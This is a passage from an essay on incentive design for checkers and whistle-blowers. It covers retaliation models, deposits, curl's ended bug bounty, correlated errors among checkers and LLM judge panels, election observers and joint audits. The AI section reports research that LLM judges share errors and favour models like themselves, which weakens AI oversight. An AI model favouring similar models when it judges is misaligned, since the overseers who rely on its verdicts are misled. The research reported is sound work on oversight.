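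The principal can give the reporter away by acting on the report. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses this problem. In an example based on its model, an official can gain 15 from corruption. If he is investigated, he loses 30 if he is corrupt and nothing if he is honest. His assistant knows whether he is corrupt but has no proof. If she stays silent and an investigation then finds corruption, she loses 10. The official can't see what she reported, but he can see whether an investigation takes place and can threaten to retaliate if it does. Any retaliation makes him lose as much as she does.

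If the principal investigates only when the assistant accuses the official, even a slight threat silences her, because there will be no investigation if she stays quiet. The official never has to carry out the threat, so he loses nothing and keeps all 15. A bounty doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant would gain 20 from an investigation she prompted, the official would only have to threaten her with a loss of 20, and he would still lose nothing.

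The threat becomes expensive if the principal sometimes investigates officials whom nobody has accused.

| Chance of investigation after silence | Chance after an accusation | Threat needed to silence her | Corrupt official's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | almost nothing | 15.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 40% | 80% | 10.0 | −1.0 |
| 40% | 100% | 6.7 | 0.3 |

In the third row, a threat of 10 leaves the assistant with an average loss of 8 whether she speaks or stays silent. If she accuses the official, she faces an 80% chance of retaliation, and if she doesn't, she faces a 40% chance of both retaliation and the penalty for silence. The official has to carry out his threat 40% of the time even when she stays silent, and corruption is no longer worthwhile for him.

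In the last row, the principal acts on every accusation, and corruption is worthwhile again. An investigation is now stronger evidence that the assistant made an accusation, so she has more to gain from silence and a smaller threat is enough to silence her. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore conclude that it may be better not to act on every report. The assistant's exposure depends on the ratio between the two chances of investigation, which is 2 in the third row and 2.5 in the last. Keeping this ratio low gives her plausible deniability, but the principal must pay to investigate honest officials, 40% of whom he investigates in this example.

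This scheme works without proof, unlike Kofman and Lawarrée's random visits. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's general model also allows for malicious reporters who want the principal to investigate an honest person.

A principal can learn little from an absence of complaints, because officials may be honest or their assistants may be afraid. To find out which, Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that the principal first investigate enough unaccused officials to make assistants willing to complain. He then raises the chances of investigating unaccused and accused officials in proportion, for example from 20% and 40% to 40% and 80%. Because the ratio is the same, an assistant whose superior behaves as before has no reason to change her report. If the share of officials accused then falls from 12% to 5%, at least 7% of officials must have been corrupt and stopped.

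Retaliation can also make ratings less reliable when two parties judge each other. Chassang and Padró i Miquel give the example of eBay, where 99.1% of the feedback in a 2002 study was positive. They attribute this to fear of a bad rating in return, although presumably most buyers were also satisfied.

### Deposits against false reports

Fiorin found no increase in false reports, but his participants could name only colleagues at their own school. A bounty open to anyone also attracts people with no inside knowledge. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and about 12,000 of them came from two people who had sent over 14,000 the year before. The agency can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025.

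A deposit would make a bad report costly from the start. Suppose a reporter must leave a deposit S, which he loses if the principal rejects his report. If the principal accepts it, he gets the deposit back and a bounty R. A report with a chance p of being right then earns pR − (1 − p)S on average, so it is worth sending only if

p ≥ S / (R + S).

With a bounty of 1,000 and a deposit of 250, a report is worth sending only if it has at least a 20% chance of being upheld. With no deposit, any guess is worth sending if it takes no effort.

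The effort of writing a report used to deter some weak reports, as a deposit does. If a plausible report takes time worth 50 to write, a reporter without a deposit needs a 5% chance of being right to break even on a bounty of 1,000. If a language model reduces that time to 1, he needs only a 0.1% chance. The principal still has to read every report. If he spends 100 on each, he spends 500 per valid report when one in five is right, but 100,000 when one in a thousand is.

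A deposit shuts out people who don't have 250 to spare, such as a student or an employee who is about to lose his job. It also deters people whose suspicion is probably wrong but would matter if it were right. A report with a 5% chance of revealing a fault worth 100,000 is well worth reading if that costs 100, but its author won't risk 250 to submit it unless the bounty is at least 4,750.

The reporter must also trust the principal, who saves the 1,000 bounty and keeps the 250 deposit each time he rejects a valid report. If reporters expect him to reject three valid reports in ten, they need a 29% chance of being right to break even, instead of 20%. The principal can reduce his temptation by giving forfeited deposits to a third party, but he would still save the bounty.

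### The end of curl's bug bounty

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, had to deal with such guesses. Curl has perhaps 30 billion installations. In April 2019, the project began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes. Over nearly seven years, the project paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer.

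The share of submissions that were genuine used to exceed 15%, but it fell below 5% in 2025. Stenberg (2025) estimated that about a fifth of that year's submissions were "AI slop" (worthless text written by a language model). Others were just as poor, but he couldn't tell whether a machine had written them. All of these reports took time to disprove.

HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project rejects his report, which works like a deposit without the money. Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, called this a mild deterrent and noted that it sometimes led people to argue about the rejection. He also required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, a free-software news site, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but still not well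 enough.

The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. Stenberg had considered charging a small fee per report, but thought it would keep out some people with real findings and that international payments and refunds would create more work. He suspected that the money was a large part of the problem, though it can't have been the only cause, since three other free software projects that paid bounties, Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no comparable rise in reports.

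Ending the bounties seemed to work at first. The project had moved its reporting to another platform at the same time, and within a month the flow of reports had "dried out substantially" (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). On 1 March, the project returned to HackerOne but still paid no bounties.

The reports then came back at about twice the 2025 rate, and a larger share of them were valid. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that 15% to 16% were confirmed, as high a share as before the trouble began, although nearly every reporter now used AI. Posting as bagder on social media, he attributed this to better tools, writing "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty, but the project clearly didn't need a bounty to attract valid reports. By late May it was receiving more than one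 report a day, which at a 15% confirmation rate means about one real vulnerability a week.

The tools still made mistakes. Stenberg describes a scan of curl in May with Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the project's security team accepted one. If a person had submitted the five separately, one acceptance in five would have been just enough to justify a deposit of 250 on each for a bounty of 1,000.

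By then, the maintainers' main problem was the number of true reports, which a deposit does not reduce. They had to verify each flaw, fix it and write a public notice. They refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to rest, and Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long time. The release scheduled for 14 October contains fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious. An Anthropic researcher found the serious one with the company's scanning tool and reported it with no bounty on offer.

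From 26 October 2026, the project requires reporters to submit less serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, but it lets anyone challenge the maintainers' judgement. One reporter had already done so in February, when he appealed to MITRE, which oversees the public register of such flaws, after the project refused to list his finding as a vulnerability. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons three times and ruled in their favour in June.

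## When do rivals miss the same errors?

Two checkers may both report no faults because they are concealing one or because neither can detect it. A large enough reward for exposing the other can get a checker to disclose a concealed fault, but rewards can reduce the number of faults that neither can detect only by paying for different methods of checking.

### The chance that both miss

If the first checker misses a share m₁ of all errors and the second a share m₂, the chance that both miss a given error is

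P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + cov.

The covariance, cov, is the amount by which joint misses exceed what independent chance would produce. It is easier to interpret as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if two equally good checkers miss exactly the same errors:

cov = ρ √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)].

If each checker misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points, to 12%. The principal pays the second checker the same wage in both cases, but adding that checker cuts uncaught errors by 8 percentage points instead of 16.

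If rival checkers tend to miss the same errors, anyone who assumes their misses are independent will put too much trust in two clean reports. Suppose one item in ten contains an error, each checker misses 20% of errors, and neither ever accuses falsely. After two clean reports, the chance that the item contains an error is about 0.4% if the misses are independent, but 1.3% if their correlation is 0.5.

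Much of the evidence on joint misses comes from software engineering. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews a technique in which separate teams write the same program and a computer compares the results. Some Airbus aircraft use it in their flight controls. Some engineers also proposed it as a cheap way to test software, by running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct wherever they agree. This assumes that people working separately will rarely make the same mistake. A principal who investigates only when his checkers disagree makes the same assumption.

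### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two universities, in Virginia and California, the same specification for a small anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other and sent questions about the specification by email. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, different for each student, before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

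Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two of the 1,255 tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were far worse than this average. In the million tests, one program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, the two would be expected to fail together less than once, but the Californian program failed all 323 tests that the Virginian one failed. The correlation between their failures is only about 0.59 because the Californian program also failed 613 other tests. Still, it could have helped catch the Virginian program's errors only when the two gave different wrong answers.

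About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its results. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest.

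The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other problems. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, in the experiment's data, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

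### Varying difficulty is enough

Checkers who have never met and have nothing in common can still miss the same errors. Eckhardt and Lee proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that this happens whenever some errors are harder to avoid than others. Their theory is about programmers, but it applies equally to checkers.

Suppose that every checker catches the easiest two-thirds of errors and has a 60% chance of missing each of the hard ones that remain. Each checker then misses 20% of all errors. If two checkers miss hard errors independently of each other, both miss a given hard error 36% of the time. Since a third of errors are hard, both miss 12% of all errors, which gives their misses a correlation of 0.5. If the principal learns that the first checker missed an error, it must be a hard one, so the chance that the second also missed it rises from 20%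 to 60%.

In general, let θ be the share of checkers who would miss a particular error. For two checkers chosen at random,

P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result under independence. The second is zero only if all errors are equally hard to find, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so they illustrated its effect with assumed figures. In their example, a majority-vote system made of programs that each fail twice in 10,000 runs needs seventeen programs, instead of five under independence, to fail less than once in a billion runs.

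If most checkers would miss an error, adding more of them makes a majority vote more likely to miss it. When each has a 60% chance of missing it, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75%. Proof is especially valuable for such errors, because if checkers can prove what they find, only one of them needs to see the error. All three miss it only 22% of the time, and all eleven less than 1%.

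### Using different methods

Two checkers can miss the same errors less often than they would if they failed independently, provided that what is hard for one is easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* by letting difficulty depend on the method. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula then becomes a covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative.

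Suppose half the errors in a company's accounts are wrong sums and half are invented stock. An auditor who works through the books misses 5% of the wrong sums and 35% of the invented stock. An auditor who counts the stock in the warehouse misses 35% of the wrong sums and 5% of the invented stock. Each misses 20% of all errors. Together, two book auditors miss 6.25% of errors, while a book auditor and a stock counter miss only 1.75%. If the two auditors' misses were independent, either pair would miss 4%.

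Littlewood and Miller used the term "forced diversity" for deliberately choosing different methods. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended the result beyond software. But it is hard to know in advance whether two methods complement each other. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from experimental data and found it positive in Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative only in another, rather contrived one.

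A different method can also be too inaccurate to help. If the stock counter missed 90% of the wrong sums and 30% of the invented stock, 7.5% of errors would get past both him and a book auditor, so a second book auditor would be better. Keeping people apart can also do harm. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps prevent mistakes in the requirements.

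Measuring how often two checkers fail together is practical only when joint failures are fairly common. To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need to see about 46,000 uses without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent where failures must be extremely rare.

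### Estimating what both missed

The principal usually doesn't know how many errors there were, but he can estimate the number from the overlap between two checkers' reports. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose each of two checkers finds 40 errors, and 32 are common to both lists. The second checker found 32 of the first one's 40 errors, or 80%. If he also found 80% of all the errors, his 40 imply a total of 50. In general, the estimate is

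total errors ≈ (first checker's finds × second checker's finds) / finds in common.

The two lists contain 48 different errors, so it appears that only two remain.

If there are also ten errors that neither checker can see, the two lists don't change and the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 60 and twelve errors remain. The method assumes that an error one checker found is no more likely than any other to be on his rival's list. This is false if both can see some errors and neither can see others.

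The estimate is also badly wrong in less extreme cases. If there are 100 errors, each checker misses 20% and the correlation is 0.5, each finds 80 errors, 72 of which the other also finds. The estimated total is about 89. They have found 88 between them, so the principal thinks about one error remains when there are twelve. The more alike the checkers are, the more their lists overlap and the fewer errors seem to be left. Checkers with complementary methods overlap less, so the estimate tends to be too high.

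A third checker with a different method can reveal that the two rivals are missing the same errors. If he finds half of the 60 errors in the first example, including six of the twelve that both rivals missed, he has found more new errors than the estimate predicted. Planted errors that both rivals miss can also reveal the problem.

### How alike language models are

Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most uses. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have cut the cost and that people are experimenting with it again. Developers also use panels of language models to judge other models' work. Both practices rely on the models making different mistakes.

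Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

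How often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err matters to a principal who relies on disagreement to spot errors. If both are wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, he gets no warning on 7.2% of all questions. Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, and those answers could mislead people in the same way.

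Goel, Strüber and colleagues used a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would, and accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

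Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the same test. They note that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and that their results don't show causation.

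Kohli (2026) measured joint errors directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asking nine models from seven families to classify the relation between two sentences, such as whether one follows from the other. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those items they gave the same wrong answer, so the principal would have seen no disagreement.

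A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Differences in difficulty between items accounted for only 7% of this gap, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty. This does not necessarily contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, whereas their theory concerns what is difficult for the population that the checkers come from. An item can be easy for people and hard for nearly every language model. Some of the "errors" may also be defensible readings of items on which the annotators were divided.

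Kohli converts the average correlation into a number of effective votes,

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or 2.6.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well newer models pick the better of two answers, using 400 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues did not establish why.

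*SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to judge labels for online shopping data, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, using different families reduced the correlation in one dataset but not in another. Using models from different companies therefore does not reliably produce different mistakes.

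| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judges, some differing only in their instructions (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Ten judges built from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Six leading and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

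More effective votes don't always mean better verdicts. By majority vote, the three leading models in the third row were right 93% of the time, and the mixed panel in the last row was right 92% of the time. The ten judges in the fourth row had as many effective votes as the mixed panel, but they were right only 60% of the time (counting ties as wrong) because each judge was much less accurate.

Mixing strong and weak models produces different mistakes. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, compared with 0.44 between two leading models. A leading model was wrong on about 11% of pairs and a small one on about 34%. By the joint-miss formula, two leading models would both be wrong on 5.5% of pairs, while a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on 4.8%. The small model is therefore a slightly better partner, but the principal would have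 to settle disagreements on about 35% of pairs instead of 11%, which is worthwhile only if settling them takes little effort.

### Paying for different finds

The principal can choose the methods himself if he knows which ones complement each other. If he doesn't, he can let the checkers choose and pay them in a way that rewards using different methods. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one auditor is already checking the books and a second can either do the same or count the stock. The table shows what the second would earn from each choice for every 100 errors in the accounts.

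| Payment rule | Second auditor checks the books | Second auditor counts the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for each error that both find | 3,313 | 3,088 |
| 50 for each error he finds | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 50 for each error he finds, split if both find it | 2,344 | 2,456 |
| 50 for each error that only he finds | 688 | 913 |

Paying for agreement makes the second auditor copy his colleague's method, although both would then miss the same 6.25 errors in 100 instead of 1.75. Strulovici's two laboratories, which earn a reward when their results match, likewise do better to use the same test kit, even if it is faulty and both test honestly. An ordinary bounty gives the second auditor no reason to prefer either method. Splitting the bounty gives him a small incentive to count the stock, and paying only for unique finds doubles that incentive.

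Payment for unique finds also rewards what the principal needs. The book auditor misses 20 errors in 100. A second book auditor finds 13.75 of these, leaving 6.25, and a stock counter finds 18.25, leaving 1.75. The method that gives the second auditor the most unique finds therefore leaves the fewest errors uncaught. Using a different method is not enough to earn more, since the poor stock counter, who missed 90% of the wrong sums, would make only 12.5 unique finds, fewer than a second book auditor.

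The payment must cover any extra cost of using a different method. Counting the stock yields 4.5 more unique finds per 100 errors, so if it costs 300 more, the principal must pay at least 67 for each unique find. But if the principal pays only for unique finds, a checker working alongside an able rival has little reason to look at all. The principal can avoid this by paying a small bounty for every confirmed find and a premium for unique ones. With a bounty of 20 and a premium of 70, the second auditor would earn 2,563 by checking the books and 2,878 by counting the stock. The difference of 315 covers the extra cost of 300.

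In 2024, Raghavan studied a similar incentive in a game that rewards players for being both accurate and different from their rivals. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, a player may do better by choosing a different language model from its competitors, even if that model isn't the most accurate, or by adding some randomness to its answers.

Checkers can cheat this payment rule by sharing their lists. Together, two book auditors find about 94 of the 100 errors, and the principal owes 1,375 for the 27.5 that only one of them found. If they compare lists and each reports half of what they found, every find looks unique and he owes 4,688. He still learns of the same errors, but the overlap disappears, so he can no longer use it to estimate how many remain. Planted errors can expose this sharing. If two checkers normally catch most of the planted errors but never both report the same one,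 they are probably dividing them up.

A unique find is worth a premium only if somebody can confirm it. Suppose nine checkers with the same training miss a fault, and a tenth with different training reports it. If the principal decides by majority vote, he will reject the correct report, and if he requires deposits, he will also keep that checker's deposit. Asking another expert with the same training as the nine is unlikely to help. The principal needs a test that doesn't depend on that training, such as counting the stock in a warehouse.

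## How have rivals behaved when set to check each other?

Elections probably bring opposed checkers together more often than any other institution. In many countries, rival parties send observers to polling stations to watch officials run the vote and count the ballots. An observer wants to expose cheating against his party but not cheating in its favour, so the system relies on the parties' observers to check each other. Parties rarely have enough volunteers for every polling station, so researchers can compare results from stations with and without observers.

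### Observers at the polling table

*Who monitors the monitor?* (Casas, Diaz and Trindade, 2017) reports that in Argentina's 2011 national elections, having an observer at a voting table raised a party's vote count there by 1.5% on average, and by up to 6% for some parties. About 280 people voted at a typical table, so a party with 15% support got about 42 votes. Its observer would have added less than one vote on average, or about two and a half at the upper end.

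Measuring such a small effect takes care, because parties recruit observers most easily where they are already popular. An earlier draft by Casas, Díaz and Trindade (2015), also called *Who monitors the monitor?*, covers 31,350 tables in Buenos Aires province. In a simple comparison, parties did about 20% better at tables where they had an observer. But Argentina assigns voters to tables within a school alphabetically, and surnames have little to do with politics, so two tables in the same school should produce similar results. When Casas and colleagues compared only tables in the same school, the draft's estimate of the difference fell to 1.2%.

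The observers' influence seems to have come from the way Argentines voted. Each party supplied its own ballot papers, which lay in piles in a closed classroom. Voters went in alone, chose a paper and put it in an envelope. While there, a voter could steal a rival party's papers, and that party's observer was responsible for replacing them. Casas and colleagues found no sign of ballot stuffing or vote buying, but their results are consistent with the theft of ballot papers.

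If so, the party would otherwise have lost some of the extra votes to theft, and its observer made the result more accurate. Other findings point to less legitimate influence. The effect was larger in municipalities with less civic spirit, which the researchers measured by the number of organ donors. One party gained 1.9% when its observer sat with others and 6.7% when he was the only one. Casas and colleagues take this as a sign of illegitimate influence. A lone observer does have more opportunity to cheat, but his party would also gain if the other parties' ballot papers ran out and nobody replaced them, even if he never touched them.

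Observers from the local mayor's party had no measurable effect, while those from challenging parties raised their own party's vote by about 1.4%. The mayors' parties were mostly winning by wide margins, so they had little reason to interfere. Politicians evidently know that fraud is possible at a voting table no rival is watching. The draft opens with a remark attributed to Rafael Pascual, a leader of the Radical Civic Union, that he has a moral duty to commit fraud if the opposition sends no observers.

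Ascencio and Rueda (2019), in *Partisan Poll Watchers and Electoral Manipulation*, studied how Mexican parties protect themselves from manipulation. Pardo's *The Effect of Partisan Poll Watchers in Presidential Runoff Elections* reports that they found turnout rose when party observers were present. Officials in Mexico read each voter's name aloud, which helps observers who are there to watch the officials also keep track of who has come to vote, including anyone their party has paid to turn out.

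### When both sides are in the room

Balance between observers is hard to study in Argentina, where seven parties ran and a table could have observers from any combination of them. Peru's presidential runoffs have only two candidates, so a classroom has no observer, one side's observer, or both. Pardo compared about 258,000 classroom vote counts from the runoffs of 2011, 2016 and 2021. Peru assigns voters to classrooms mostly by surname, which limits political differences between classrooms, and he used each classroom's first-round results to adjust for the differences that remained.

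The table shows how each combination changed the result compared with classrooms that had no observer. "Winner" and "loser" refer to the national result.

| Observers present | Winner's lead (percentage points) | Invalid votes (percentage points) | Length of count (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's only | +0.31 | +0.01 | +0.13 |
| Loser's only | −0.38 | −0.11 | −0.56 |
| Both | −0.01 | −0.08 | +1.27 |

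A lone observer from either side shifted the lead towards his own side. When both sides had observers, the lead was the same as in classrooms with none, but the count took longer and officials rejected fewer ballots. The changes in counting time and rejected ballots were statistically clear only when both sides had observers.

Peruvian officials supply a single ballot that lists every candidate, so nobody can steal a rival's ballot papers. Observers can still argue about unclear ballots during the count, such as when a voter circled a party instead of crossing it, or marked the candidate's photograph instead of the party's logo. If observers had filled in unused ballots, turnout would have risen or blank votes fallen, but Pardo found no clear effect on turnout and almost none on blank votes. He concludes that observers mostly influenced the count by arguing, which the rules allow.

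The winner's national lead was only about 0.2 percentage points in 2016 and 2021, less than a lone observer's effect on a classroom's result. In 2021, the loser's observers could therefore have changed the outcome if they had been alone in every classroom, but they were alone in only 12.9% of them, and the winner's in 5.1%. If Pardo's average effects hold for that year, lone observers moved the national result by about 0.03 points towards the loser, a sixth of the winning margin.

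The parties prevented a larger imbalance by often placing observers in the same classrooms. Both were present in 34% of classrooms, almost the most that their numbers allowed, compared with about 23% if they had placed their observers independently. Each party apparently sends observers where the other has them, which keeps lone observers rare but leaves about half of all classrooms with no observer.

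Having observers from both sides stopped either side from gaining an advantage, but this doesn't prove the count was accurate. Two observers arguing equally hard for opposite sides would leave the lead unchanged even if all their arguments were wrong. The fall in invalid votes suggests they saved some valid votes from being rejected, though only about one for every six classrooms. Officials destroy the ballots after the count, so nobody can check. Pardo leaves open whether a lone observer corrects mistakes or introduces bias.

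### Two rivals and an absent third

In Paraguay, political parties count the votes. Each voting table has three poll workers, and the three largest parties in the legislature are entitled to one each. In 2018, these were the Colorado party (which had ruled during the dictatorship), the Liberals, and the smaller, left-wing Frente Guasu. The poll workers settle disputes by majority vote.

The plan depends on all three workers turning up. Duarte and Carrizosa (2023), in *Getting a Seat at the (Electoral) Table*, matched the identity numbers on the tally sheets of some 21,000 tables with party membership records. More than 21,000 poll workers, over a third of those registered in advance, had been replaced by election day. Any voter at the polling station can fill a vacancy. The two large parties had more supporters on hand and more money for their workers' transport and meals, so many tables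 ended up with two workers from one large party and one from the other.

The researchers again compared tables within the same polling station and adjusted for the share of voters who belonged to each party. A party with two of the three workers tended to do better by around half a percentage point or less. Smaller parties tended to lose votes when the Colorados and Liberals held all three posts between them, whichever had the majority. This happened mainly in elections by proportional representation, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes.

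Duarte and Carrizosa explain this by the two large parties' incentives. If their workers each take two votes from an absent party in a legislative election, both parties may win more seats. In a presidential election, doing the same would leave the gap between them unchanged, so neither would gain. The same workers at the same table can therefore have a reason to collude when they count the legislative ballots but not the presidential ones. The principal can't assume that two checkers with opposed interests will protect someone they both want to see lose.

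The evidence for collusion is only suggestive, as Duarte and Carrizosa say. An absent party would also lose votes if the other two argued only for their own unclear ballots. And several smaller parties had joined the Liberals in an alliance for the presidential election, so the remaining ones had fewer votes to lose in that race. Paraguay discarded its paper ballots after the count, an example of what Strulovici calls information attrition. Only the tally sheet that all three workers had signed remained, so the absent party had no other record with which to challenge the count.

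### Rating a competitor's work

Observers argue about ballots everybody in the room can see. Rivals are harder to hold to the truth when they judge something less definite, such as the quality of each other's work. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm tested this with students who prepared letters and addressed envelopes by hand. The students then counted and rated one another's output. A postal worker also rated its quality, so the researchers could tell when the students were unfair.

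In some sessions, students were paid only for what they produced. In others, the student with the highest output also won a bonus. When outside figures decided the winner, the bonus made students work harder. When the rivals' reports decided it, students marked each other down, and the bonus reduced output because they expected others to sabotage them. Letting rivals judge each other can therefore worsen their work as well as their judgements.

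Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing reported a similar experiment in *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (2016). Participants created pictures on a computer, submitted them to one of three exhibitions and reviewed other people's submissions. Under one set of rules, everyone whose picture was accepted earned a fixed reward, while under the other, everyone accepted by the same exhibition shared a single reward.

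Competition led to more original and varied pictures, but also more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. The researchers then collected 23,627 online ratings from people with no stake in the game. Reviewers had rejected more pictures under competition, but the accepted ones were no better on average because more good pictures had been rejected too.

Suppose, for example, that three artists share a prize of 90, so that each gets 30. If one of them gets another's picture rejected, his share rises to 45. He gains 15 whether the picture was bad or good, so he has a reason to reject it but no reason to look at it closely. A bounty for confirmed faults would pay him only for rejecting a bad picture. A deposit against false claims would not help, because nobody can prove that a low mark for originality is wrong.

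Both experiments used short tasks and low stakes, and professional reviewers may have more scruples or more to lose. But the experiments show that rivals don't need an agreement or a previous grudge to treat each other unfairly when each gains from giving the other a low rating and nobody checks the ratings.

### Two audit firms and one set of accounts

Some countries have required two audit firms to examine the same company and sign a single report. In theory, each firm can catch what the other misses, and the client is less able to put pressure on either. Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye challenged this in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014). In their model, a joint audit by a large and a small firm can produce less precise evidence than an audit by the large firm alone, because each firm relies on the other's work. The client can also play the firms off against each other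 and side with the one whose opinion it prefers, which Deng and colleagues call internal opinion shopping.

When two firms share the cost of a failed audit, each can have too little reason to do extra work. Suppose an extra week of work costs 1 and lowers the chance of a failure by 1.5 percentage points, and a failure costs 100. A firm working alone would save 1.5 on average, which is more than the week costs, so it does the work. If two firms split the cost of failure equally, each would save only 0.75 by doing the extra week, so neither does.

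Denmark required joint audits of listed companies until 2005, when it made them optional. In *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (2017), Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen found that joint audits cost more but that the accounts were no better, as measured by abnormal accruals. These are accounting adjustments larger than a company's business seems to explain. They can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits, but a well-hidden fraud might not show up in them. Companies that kept two auditors by choice may also have differed in other ways from those that dropped one.

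France still requires joint audits of companies that publish consolidated accounts, and its auditing rules tell each firm to review the other's work. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009) found that French companies with one of the four largest audit firms had smaller profit-raising accruals than companies with none, and those with two had smaller ones still. But all the companies they studied had two auditors, so the study can't show whether joint audits work better than single ones. Companies also choose their auditors, and those with nothing to hide may be more willing to hire two large firms.

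André, Broye and colleagues (2016) compared France, which requires two audit firms, with Italy and the United Kingdom, which require only one. They found higher fees in France but no evidence of better accounts. The countries differ in many ways besides the number of auditors, but the result agrees with the Danish one.

Neither country has really tried cross-auditing. Joint auditors sign one report and share the blame if it is wrong. An auditor who finds a mistake in the other's work earns no reward for exposing it, and the client may blame both of them for the trouble. Kofman and Lawarrée's checkers, by contrast, report separately, and each is paid when the other's report proves false.

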